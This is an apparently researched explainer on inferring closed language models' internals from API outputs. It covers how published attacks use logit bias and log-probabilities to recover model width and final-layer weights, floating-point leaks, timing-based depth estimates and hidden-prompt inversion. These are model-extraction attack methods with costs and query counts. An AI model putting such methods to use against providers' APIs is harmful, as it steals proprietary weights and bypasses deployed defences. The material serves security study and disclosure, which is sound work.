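# What can be inferred about a language model's internals from its API outputs alone

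## What an API shows and what a model contains

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a prompt and gets back text, sometimes with a few numbers attached. The company keeps private the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and most facts about how it built the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model released in September 2026, lists a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, a price of $50 per million output tokens (words or word fragments) and a limit of 1,050,000 tokens on the text the model can handle at once. It does not list the number of weights, known as the parameter count, or the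 number of layers.

Competitors want to know how big a language model is, and safety researchers want to know whether it has goals that its answers do not reveal. Someone with the weights can do white-box work, running the model and reading every intermediate number. Everyone else does black-box work, using only inputs and outputs. Black-box results range from exact figures that a provider later confirmed to guesses based on what a chatbot wrote about itself. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know roughly what happens between the prompt and the answer, and how much of that the API returns.

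### From a prompt to a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024).

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. This vector is the token's initial hidden state, which a stack of layers then updates. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, so "France" can affect the vector at "is". A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector has the same length in every layer. This length is called the hidden dimension, or width, and ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 in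 LLaMA, Meta's family of open-weight models. The hidden state at a given layer and position is also called an activation.

After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state *h* at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix *W* that has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *Wh*

Each entry of *z* is a logit, the raw score for one possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

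*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/τ)

The number τ is the temperature. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 2 they would be closer together, at about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and as the temperature approached zero, the probability of "Paris" would approach 1. The serving software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. Users can sometimes restrict the draw with a setting called top_p, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability.

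The visible text is a sequence of tokens, each drawn at random from a probability vector that the model produces at the end of a long computation. A log-probability is the logarithm of one entry in that vector (about −0.41 for "Paris" at temperature 1). It carries more information than the drawn token, but it also comes from the final step.

Many large models use a mixture of experts (MoE), in which some or all of the feed-forward steps consist of many parallel sub-networks called experts. A small router scores the experts using the token's hidden state, and the model sends the token through the few with the highest scores and adds up their results. Routing happens separately for every token at every MoE layer, so a single sentence can involve thousands of routing choices, and it makes little sense to ask which expert answered a question. An MoE model's size can be given as its total number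 of parameters or as the smaller number that are active for any one token.

A circuit is the set of internal components and connections that carry out a particular computation. One well-known circuit continues repeated sequences. An attention component in an early layer records the preceding token at each position. A later component uses those records to find where the current token last appeared and raises the logit of the token that followed it. Researchers look for circuits by switching components off or swapping in activations from another prompt, then measuring how the output changes, but an API doesn't allow either intervention.

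### What providers return

All providers return text, which is enough for some measurements. A user who sends the same prompt 1,000 times can estimate the probability of a common first token to within a couple of percentage points by counting. Counting is impractical for a token with a probability of one in a million, because it would take millions of samples. Log-probabilities matter so much to outside researchers because they can reveal such a probability in one request.

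OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of the company's two main text interfaces, documents a fairly generous set of options. A user can request the log-probability of each output token and of up to 20 top alternatives at each position. The logit_bias setting adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. Responses also include metadata, such as token counts and the service tier that handled the request. OpenAI has deprecated the seed setting, which offered best-effort repeatable sampling without a guarantee.

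An API also exposes response time, which a provider cannot easily hide. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of layers in a model partly from the delay before its first token. But response time depends on the hardware and the load as well as on the model. OpenAI sells the same model at several speeds. Its *Changelog* (2026) records the announcement in August 2026 of a tier for GPT-5.6 Sol that runs up to 14 times faster than the standard one. A user can therefore infer little about a model from its response time without knowing, or being able to assume, what it was running on.

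APIs now give less access to log-probabilities, though the restrictions are less uniform than some accounts suggest. In 2023 OpenAI stopped letting users combine two options that together returned log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed an attack that recovered the final matrix of some OpenAI models, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Ellis and colleagues write that most commercial providers now expose only one log-probability per generated token and no longer allow logit bias. OpenAI's API reference still documents both log-probabilities for alternative tokens and logit bias, with a warning that support varies by model.

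GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature or top_p and returns no log-probabilities. Like other reasoning models, it writes out intermediate working before it answers, and OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to drop these settings for any GPT-6 model while reasoning is on. Users can switch reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the API can return the reasoning tokens in encrypted form, which lets a developer pass them back in a later request without reading them.

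An API's actual behavior can also differ from its documentation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the sampled token's log-probability but gave server errors when asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.1 returned five without error. One user later reported that GPT-5.4 was returning 20.

Anthropic has gradually restricted developers' control over sampling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts a temperature or a top_p value but not both, according to an Anthropic migration guide. By Claude Opus 4.7, the API ignored both settings and a related one, top_k, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* (OpenRouter resells access to many companies' models). Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) explain that sending any of the three to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can produce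 an error. The API also omits that model's reasoning text from the response unless the developer asks for a summary.

In November Anthropic added that text from three of its models carries a watermark, though text from one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, might lack it when a request changes the sampling settings. That exception suggests the watermark affects which tokens are chosen. If so, probabilities estimated by counting samples reflect both the model and the watermark.

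Google, meanwhile, added access to log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Documentation from LangChain, a library for building on language models, gives the range as 1 to 20 candidates. A user has since complained, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that Google's newer interface lacks the option.

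Dong also writes that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box", which seems much too strong. A list of alternatives shows which other tokens were close but not why, and two models that work quite differently could return the same list.

### Kinds of claim about the inside

Some claims about a model's internals are stronger than others. One way to compare them is to consider how someone with the weights would check each one.

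| Claim about | Example | Check with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | The hidden dimension is 4,096 | Read it from the model's configuration |
| Weights | These numbers are the final matrix | Compare them with the stored matrix |
| Activations and routing on one input | On this token, layer 20 used experts 3 and 17 | Run the prompt and record what happens |
| Algorithm or circuit | The model adds numbers by carrying digits, as in school | Change internal components and see whether the answers change as predicted |
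| Lasting goals | The model is trying to please whoever grades it | No agreed test |

The width is a single whole number that is the same for every prompt, so thousands of queries can all provide evidence about it. The final matrix of a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 has about 410 million entries, but these are also fixed, so evidence about them still accumulates across queries. Activations and routing change with every token, so a measurement on one prompt may be little help in inferring their values on the next.

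Claims about algorithms are harder in another way, because an algorithm is a higher-level description of the numbers, and two researchers with complete access to a model can disagree about whether that description fits. Claims about goals are harder still, because they are partly predictions about how the model will act in untested situations.

It is easy to mistake evidence about one row of the table for evidence about another. For instance, even good evidence that a model is a mixture of experts does not indicate which experts handled a particular prompt.

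### When outputs settle a question

A very small network shows what outputs can and cannot fix. It takes one number *x*, multiplies it by an incoming weight *w*, applies a ReLU (a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero), and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight *v*:

*f*(*x*) = *v* · max(0, *wx*)

With *w* = 2 and *v* = 3, an input of 1 gives 6, an input of 2 gives 12, and any negative input gives 0. Doubling the incoming weight *w* to 4 and halving the outgoing weight *v* to 1.5 doubles the number in the middle but leaves every output the same. No number of queries can distinguish these two networks from each other, or from the infinitely many others made by multiplying *w* by a positive number and dividing *v* by the same number. The outputs do fix the product *wv*, which is 6 in all of these networks.

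A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves all outputs the same. An internal property is identifiable if it has the same value in every model under consideration that fits the observed outputs. Here the product of the two weights is identifiable, but the individual weights are not.

Under that definition, what is identifiable depends on which networks are considered possible, even when the outputs are the same. If the network might have two hidden units instead of one, the number of units is no longer identifiable, because a unit with product 1 and a unit with product 5 add up to the same function as the single unit. If the network's builder is instead known to always set *w* to 1, a single query with a positive input is enough to determine *v*.

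The choice of queries also matters. Someone who tried only negative inputs would see only zeros and could not work out even the product. Trying other inputs would fix that problem, but it would not resolve a symmetry.

Language models also have symmetries. Adding 5 to all three logits in the Paris example gives 7, 6 and 5, and softmax returns the same probabilities. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) point out in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that each probability distribution corresponds to a line of logit vectors. An API that returned every log-probability would therefore reveal the differences between logits but not their absolute level. Carlini and colleagues encountered a larger symmetry when they recovered the final matrix, which they could determine only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix.

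None of this makes weights unrecoverable in general. Carlini and colleagues recount that researchers have reconstructed entire small ReLU networks that behave the same as the original on every input. Those methods change the input by tiny amounts and measure how the output changes. Language models take tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. They also contain attention and other components that those methods cannot handle, are orders of magnitude larger, and return numbers of limited precision. These obstacles are mostly practical, and a better method might overcome some of them. But resolving a symmetry would take outside information about the weights, which no query can supply.

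Different models can fit the same API outputs, so an inference about a model's internals is only as good as the assumption that rules out the alternatives. Sometimes that assumption is based on the algebra of how transformers produce logits and is hard to doubt. Often it is based on open models. Researchers find a relation between outputs and some internal property in models with public weights, then apply it to a closed model. For example, Finlayson and colleagues observe that most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so 7 billion is a sensible guess for a closed model of that width. They add that the total could be much higher if the closed model is a mixture of experts, which can't be determined from the width alone.

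## Recovering the final layer of OpenAI's models

In March 2024, two research groups independently published nearly the same method for measuring a closed model's width from its API outputs. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the final matrix of two OpenAI models, apart from one ambiguity that no query could remove. Their result is probably the best-supported inference about the inside of a commercial language model, because it follows from linear algebra and OpenAI checked the answers.

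### Why logits reveal the width

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens computes 100,000 logits at each step, all from a hidden state with only a few thousand entries. Since *z* = *Wh*, the logit vector is a weighted sum of the columns of *W*, with the entries of *h* as the weights. If *h* has length *d*, then *W* has *d* columns, so every logit vector the model can produce lies in the space those columns span, which has at most *d* dimensions. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

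Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, and a width of 2. The table gives its final matrix and the logits for three prompts, P, Q and R, whose hidden states are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (1, −3).

| Token | Row of *W* | Logit for P | Logit for Q | Logit for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
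| E | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | −5 |

An outsider with only the logits can work out that R's column equals Q's column minus twice P's. Any further prompt would also give a combination of P's and Q's columns, so the number of independent columns stays at 2, the model's width. The logits of different tokens are also related. For example, C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's. Anyone who has worked out these relations can calculate all five logits from two.

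For a real model, researchers stack the logit vectors into a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how far the data extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The toy matrix has singular values of 10.9, 7.8 and 0. Real outputs contain rounding errors, so values that would otherwise be zero are tiny instead. If the API returned −5.01 instead of −5 for token E on prompt R, the smallest singular value would be about 0.002. Researchers estimate the width by counting the singular values before the steepest drop. Here the steepest drop is from 7.8 to 0.002, so the estimate is two.

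The number of sizeable singular values cannot exceed *d*, and it reaches *d* only if the columns of *W* are independent, the hidden states vary in all *d* directions, and the researcher uses more than *d* prompts and more than *d* tokens. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found that the number grew as they added prompts until it reached 2,048, then stopped.

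In tests on six open models, the method measured the width to within one dimension for five. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which the method gave 757 instead of 768. At the precision the model normally runs at, its hidden states occupy only 757 directions. The other 11 appear at higher precision, with very small singular values. So the method correctly counted the dimensions in use, which can be fewer than the width given in the configuration file.

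### Rebuilding the logits

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned full logit vectors. However, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Together, these two features were enough to recover the full logit vectors.

A large bias pushes an unlikely token into the top five, where its log-probability becomes visible. The bias also changes the total that softmax divides by, and this shifts every log-probability by the same unknown amount. Comparing the token with a reference token in the same response cancels the shift. If *y* stands for a returned log-probability, *B* for the bias, *i* for the promoted token and *R* for the reference, then

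*z*ᵢ − *z*ᴿ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᴿ − *B*

In the earlier example, "Paris", "Lyon" and "the" had logits 2, 1 and 0. Adding a bias of 10 to "the" makes its log-probability about −0.0005 and that of "Paris" about −8.0005. The difference is 8, and subtracting the bias of 10 gives −2, the difference between their original logits.

Each request yields four new logits because the reference takes one of the five places, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests for a single prompt. Measuring the width alone takes fewer requests, because any subset of more than *d* tokens is enough. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number further by using the bias to make the model repeat one token many times, so that each position in the response supplied four logits for a slightly longer prompt.

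Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had already used logit bias this way in *Language Model Inversion*, recovering one token's log-probability per request from an API that showed the top two.

Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API did not always return the same distribution for the same request. It seemed to return one of several slightly different ones, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They therefore left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the gap between them to identify which copy had produced each response. This took up one more of the five places and required repeated requests. They estimated that, for a model like GPT-3.5-turbo with four such versions, it raised the number of requests per logit vector from 25,000 to 133,000.

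### What OpenAI confirmed

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to try the method on five models available on January 1, 2024, including Ada and Babbage, two small GPT-3 models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
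| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The researchers withheld the two GPT-3.5 figures at OpenAI's request. They extracted the full matrix only for ada and babbage, to protect the weights of the other three models.

They also compared the two recovered matrices with the real ones. Each recovered matrix differs from the original by an unknown *d* × *d* mixing of its columns, so they first found the mixing that brought the two closest together. The remaining error was about 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. On open models, a similar comparison using a randomly initialized matrix gave an error of about 0.02. The fitting step does not explain the close match, because each column has at most 2,048 adjustable numbers to satisfy tens of thousands of equations, one for each token in the vocabulary.

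OpenAI's confirmation also rules out a faked width, which the algebra cannot do. A provider could make a model appear wider by adding columns to *W* and feeding them small random numbers. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small, making it appear 1,024 wide. Without a confirmation, an outsider has to assume that the provider hasn't done this.

The same data also provide evidence about the type of normalization these models use. Most transformers normalize the hidden state just before the final matrix, using either LayerNorm or a simpler variant called RMSNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension. A fixed offset added afterwards usually hides the loss, but subtracting the average logit vector from all the others cancels the offset and reveals it. Ada and babbage were both missing this dimension, which is consistent with LayerNorm,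 the method GPT-2 used and GPT-3 largely inherited.

### The published guess for GPT-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues had no agreement with OpenAI to withhold anything, and they published an estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's width. They first validated their method on open Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, then collected nearly 6,000 output distributions from the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated the width at 4,096.

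The paper's estimate is lower than its measurement because it assumes that the model's width is a power of two, as widths traditionally are. The nearest power of two below the measured range is 4,096. The paper argues that corrupted outputs can only add dimensions, so the measured figure is probably too high. About 500 bad responses among the 6,000 would account for the difference.

That is possible, but the power-of-two convention is weaker than they suggest. OpenAI confirmed a width of 1,536 for babbage-002, and Meta's LLaMA family includes widths of 5,120 and 6,656, none of which is a power of two. A width of 4,608, which is a multiple of 128, would fit the raw measurement without any corrupted outputs. OpenAI's confirmation to the other group does not settle the matter, because the number is secret and that group tested different versions of the model. The data support a width of at most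 about 4,650. A width of 4,096 is a reasonable guess, and any parameter count based on it involves further guesswork.

Once someone has mapped the low-dimensional space, about *d* logits are enough to calculate all the rest, just as A and B determined C, D and E in the toy example. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would reduce the number of requests needed to get a new full distribution from a model like GPT-3.5-turbo to about 800. They also pointed out that the space differs between models, so it can help identify which model produced an output.

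### What stayed hidden

The unknown mixing of columns is a symmetry of the kind described earlier. Take any invertible *d* × *d* matrix *G*, replace *W* with *WG*, and replace every hidden state *h* with *G*⁻¹*h*. The two changes cancel:

(*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*) = *Wh*

In the toy model, one such change turns the rows for A to E into (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the hidden state for prompt P from (1, 2) into (−1, 2). Token E's logit is still 1 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 5, and the other logits don't change either.

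The change preserves some facts about the matrix, such as row C being the sum of rows A and B, but it can alter angles. Rows A and B are perpendicular in the original and 45 degrees apart in the altered version. Researchers often use the angle between two tokens' vectors to measure how similarly the model treats the tokens, and a matrix recovered only up to a general *G* could give them almost any similarity.

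This is a true symmetry only if the earlier layers can supply the altered hidden states. Carlini and colleagues proved that they can if *G* is a rotation or reflection, even in a transformer with the usual normalization. Normalization divides a vector by its length, which rotations and reflections don't change. A *G* that stretches some directions more than others can change the length, so in principle it can be detected. Normalized hidden states lie on a sphere, and the final matrix turns that sphere into an ellipsoid whose shape shows how much stretching took place.

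The researchers used this to recover the matrix of the tiny Pythia-14M up to a rotation. The computation can grow with the sixth power of the width, so they considered it impractical for large production models. For ada, whose width is 1,024, recovering the matrix up to a general *G* leaves about 1,050,000 numbers undetermined, and recovering it up to a rotation would still leave about 524,000.

Knowing how the weights are stored might remove the remaining ambiguity. Companies often compress weights so that each number can take only a small set of values. Almost every choice of *G* would produce values outside that set, so the true matrix should be identifiable. But no efficient method of searching for it is known in general, and Carlini and colleagues only suggest the search as future work.

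The attack recovered nothing from before the final matrix, *W*. The attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the number of layers all stayed unknown, and those layers make up most of ada and babbage. The rank argument needs the last step to be linear, but the step before *W* is nonlinear. In a post accompanying the paper, the authors wrote that even one nonlinear step breaks the method, and they doubted that any direct extension could recover a whole model.

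### After March 2024

The group told providers about the method in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Users noticed within days, and one wrote in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the bias still affected which token came out but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. At about the same time, OpenAI raised the number of alternative tokens users could see from five to 20, according to another forum thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* Each request could then return more information, but users could no longer choose which tokens it covered.

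Users can still recover logits through logit bias without seeing any log-probabilities. At temperature zero, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so a user can raise the bias on another token until the model outputs that one instead. The bias at that point equals the gap between the two logits, and a binary search finds it in a modest number of requests. Carlini and colleagues reduced this to 3.7 requests per logit by biasing many tokens at once. The method that OpenAI blocked needed 0.25, so the restriction means an attacker needs about 15 times as many requests. Removing logit bias would stop both methods, but OpenAI has kept it for some models.

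Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so even a full list of log-probabilities doesn't reveal that constant. Researchers have since found that it can be inferred from token choices alone. This would be impossible in exact arithmetic, but computers round, and Chen and Gong (2026) exploit the rounding in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*. A 32-bit floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between representable values widen as the numbers grow. The gap is about 0.000002 just below 32 and twice that just above it.

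They give an example in which two tokens have logits of either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875, which produce identical probabilities. Adding a bias of 2 to the leading token and slightly more than 4 to the second would, in exact arithmetic, put the second token slightly ahead in both cases. In 32-bit arithmetic, the higher pair ties at 32, because representable numbers there are too far apart to register the small excess. They are closer together around 31.875, so in the lower pair the second token still wins. If the software breaks ties in favor of the leading token, one request is enough to distinguish the two cases.

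Chen and Gong can recover two logits exactly, including the constant, with at most 52 such requests. This worked on all 128 test inputs for a small Qwen model, on each of three widely used serving programs. They also recovered the final matrix of a small model with a width of 64 using only token choices, but only up to an invertible mixing of its columns, because rounding in the bias step does not resolve that symmetry.

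The result requires that the user know roughly how large the logits are, and that the server's software add the bias in 32-bit arithmetic and always pick the top token. Chen and Gong tested open models on software they ran themselves. A provider can close the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. Still, the constant can be identified for some transformers running on real chips, even though it is unidentifiable in theory.

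### Number formats from 20 log-probabilities

Rounding also lets a user work out which number format a model's logits use. Companies save memory and time by using formats with fewer digits, and they rarely disclose which format they chose. The common 16-bit format, BF16, can represent only 65,536 values, while the standard 32-bit format, FP32, can represent about four billion.

An API usually returns log-probabilities as 32-bit numbers, whatever format the logits were in. Each log-probability is a logit minus a normalizing constant that is the same for every token in the response. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026) search for a constant that can be added to all 20 returned values to give numbers that a coarse format can represent. In one of their examples, the log-probabilities begin −1.0124, −2.3718 and −2.8288. Adding about 3.1374 gives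 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.30859375, which are all valid BF16 values. If the logits were in a finer format, it would be extremely unlikely for all 20 to fit the coarser one by chance. The search takes milliseconds because the first log-probability leaves at most 65,536 constants to try.

Zhang and colleagues found BF16 logits in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and FP32 logits in GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two Gemini 2.0 models. For each model, at least 97 of the 100 prompts gave the same result. The BF16 finding is stronger because a match is direct evidence of a pattern in the numbers, whereas the procedure returns FP32 whenever no coarser format fits. They note that any 32-bit arithmetic applied to the logits before softmax, such as rescaling, would also produce an FP32 result. GPT-4's logits could therefore have started in a coarser format that a later step obscured.

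No provider has confirmed these findings. They also concern only the logits, and a model can use other formats in its other layers.

### Estimating the width from one log-probability at a time

NightVision, which Ellis and colleagues published in July 2026, uses the log-probability of the token the model outputs and the response time. It doesn't need logit bias or a list of alternative tokens. The stage that estimates the model's width uses the same rank argument as the 2024 methods, but filling in the matrix is much harder.

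Each entry in the matrix is one token's log-probability for one prompt, and a user obtains it only when the model picks that token. The rank argument also requires the same set of more than *d* tokens for every prompt. Ellis and colleagues therefore look for prompts that make the model's choice as random as possible. Strings of five characters from sets such as emoji, Braille and Arabic work well because the next token is hard to predict. They use 20,000 of these strings, sample each up to a million times at a temperature of 2, and discard the prompts and tokens with the most gaps until the matrix has no missing entries.

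In tests on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. Errors averaged 9% for mixture-of-experts models and reached 49% to 64% for the hardest dense models.

The singular values explain why such errors occur when the 2024 results were exact. With nearly complete logit vectors, the singular values fall by several orders of magnitude right at *d*. In NightVision's data they decline smoothly, with no obvious cutoff. NightVision therefore uses a rule that looks for a bend in the curve, tuned on seven other models, and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128. The theorem about rank still holds, but the estimate of *d* depends on where the rule places the bend.

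With too few samples, NightVision can underestimate a model's width. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, but even with the largest sampling budget, the method searched only between 1,655 and 3,077, so it could not have found the right answer. Someone studying a closed model could collect more samples and see whether the estimate kept rising. But for a model with billions of parameters, the method needs more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at a dollar per million tokens. To get within 30% of the true width, NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the older logit-bias method would have. It cannot run on models that return no log-probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra.

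The timing stage is much cheaper, at 10 million tokens, and rests on calibration on open models. Attention compares every token in a prompt with the tokens before it, so for very long prompts the work per layer grows with the square of the prompt's length. Ellis and colleagues model the delay *T* before the first output token as

*T* ≈ *βLℓ*²*d* + *α*

where *L* is the number of layers, *ℓ* is the prompt's length, and *β* and *α* depend on the hardware and software. They fit *β* and *α* on open models of known size. They then time the target model on prompts of different lengths, insert the estimated width, and solve for *L*. A width that is 23% too low makes the depth come out 30% too high.

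Ellis and colleagues estimate a parameter count from width and depth by assuming the proportions of a typical Llama model. Each layer then has about 13*d*² parameters, and the input and output token tables together add 2*d* for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256, this correctly gives 8.0 billion, but the default proportions come from that same design. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 48 layers and a width of 2,048, the same method gives about 3.2 billion, while the true total is 30.5 billion. Ellis and colleagues use a model's actual proportions where they have them, but no outsider has them for a closed model.

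When NightVision was given the correct width, its estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models above 3 billion parameters. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100%. In another comparison, which used NightVision's own width estimates on models from 4 billion to 30 billion parameters, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. Estimates this rough can still distinguish a model with 8 billion parameters from one with 800 billion, but not from one with 12 billion.

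The formula also fails for some designs. Qwen 3.5 models replace some attention layers with a type whose computation does not grow with the square of the prompt's length, and they needed a different *β*. An outsider would have to know or guess whether a closed model had such layers before choosing *β*. Ellis and colleagues also measured on GPUs they controlled, sending one request at a time, whereas an outsider timing a commercial endpoint knows neither the hardware nor the load.

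## Reading hidden states from token probabilities

With enough log-probabilities, a user can recover the last layer's hidden state for a particular prompt, up to an unknown linear map that is the same for all prompts. The model's earlier computations are much harder to recover.

### Recovering the last hidden state

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, give a short method. The user picks one token as a reference, *R*, and subtracts its log-probability from those of *d* other tokens, where *d* is the model's width. As in the logit-bias method, this leaves only differences between logits. If *w*ᵢ is token *i*'s row in the final matrix and *h* is the hidden state, then

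log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ᴿ = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᴿ) · *h*

Together, the *d* differences equal *Ah*, where *A* is an unknown *d* × *d* matrix. *A* is the same for every prompt as long as the user keeps the same tokens. If *A* is invertible, the differences contain the same information as *h*. Someone who has already recovered the final matrix up to an unknown mixing of its columns can solve for the hidden state *h*, but the answer has the same ambiguity.

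The table illustrates this with the toy model that has five tokens and a width of 2. It lists the true hidden states for prompts P, Q and R, and two recovered versions that both use token E as the reference.

| | True state | Recovered from tokens A and B | Recovered from tokens C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 2) | (−4, −3) | (−2, −5) |
| Q | (3, 1) | (−2, −4) | (−1, 0) |
| R | (1, −3) | (6, 2) | (3, 10) |
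| Angle between P and Q | 45° | 27° | 68° |

The method needs more than *d* log-probabilities for the same tokens on every prompt, and few APIs now allow that. A response with 20 log-probabilities gives 19 differences, which is 19 equations for a hidden state with thousands of unknown entries. A few top probabilities also give little information about the final matrix. *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a randomly initialized matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens.

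### What can still be compared

In every column of the table, R equals Q minus twice P. An invertible linear map preserves relations like this one. It also keeps parallel differences parallel, and if a flat boundary separates two groups of hidden states, a flat boundary will also separate the recovered versions. A linear probe trained on recovered states could therefore distinguish, say, French prompts from English ones as accurately as one trained on the real states.

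The recovered states do not preserve the angles between the true hidden states, as the last row shows, so how similar two states appear depends on which tokens the user picked. One way to remove this dependence is to rescale the recovered states so that they vary equally in all directions over a large set of prompts. Every choice of tokens then gives the same angles, but these are angles in the rescaled space and can differ from those that someone with the weights would measure.

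Individual coordinates also lose their meaning. Each entry in a recovered vector mixes all the entries in the true one, so a user who finds that the 512th recovered entry rises on French text learns nothing about the model's own 512th entry.

Recovering the true angles would require narrowing the unknown map to a rotation by fitting the ellipsoid on which normalization places the logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta did this for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64 in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025). They estimate that GPT-3.5-turbo would require about 10.8 million output vectors and more than $150,000 in queries. For a typical model with 70 billion parameters, they extrapolate that fitting the ellipsoid would take thousands of years on 64 processors. Even a successful fit would leave an unknown rotation, so the coordinates would still be mixed.

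In language models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property like this, so does every other model with exactly the same next-token probabilities.

The simplest version of the theorem requires that the hidden states, and the differences between token rows, span all the available dimensions. Suppose the toy model's hidden state had a third coordinate, and the final matrix multiplied it by zero for every token. That coordinate could hold any value without affecting the logits, so two models could have different values there and still produce identical outputs.

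### Why the earlier layers stay hidden

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the state it received. If the state after the last layer is (1, 2), that layer could have received (1, 0) and added (0, 2), or received (3, 3) and added (−2, −1). The logits are the same either way, so they do not reveal what the layer received. They also do not reveal which experts handled the token in a mixture-of-experts model, because routing takes place inside the layers, before the final state is computed.

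In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) builds a small network to measure how much of a model's internals can't be inferred from its outputs. The network's hidden states have 64 entries, but the inputs to its feed-forward block vary in only eight directions, so 87.5% of the degrees of freedom in the block's first weight matrix, which has 2,048 entries, have no effect on any output. Khilar also adds two hidden units that cancel each other out, which increases the block from 32 units to 34 without changing any output.

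The recovered states contain some information about the block. They spread over 40 dimensions but lie on a curved surface with only about eight, which indicates that a nonlinear step has bent a simpler set of inputs. This is a toy network, designed so that most of the weights would not matter. Khilar does not determine how much stays hidden in realistic models.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

The last hidden state contains a lot of information about the text that produced it. *Language Model Inversion* trained a second model, called an inverter, to guess a hidden prompt from the full probability vector for one output token. Nazir and colleagues instead give their inverter the recovered hidden states for many consecutive output tokens. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they estimate that recovering each state would take about 4,600 log-probabilities, compared with about 100,000 for the full vector. Recovering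 the states for 21 tokens would therefore take fewer log-probabilities than getting the full vector for one.

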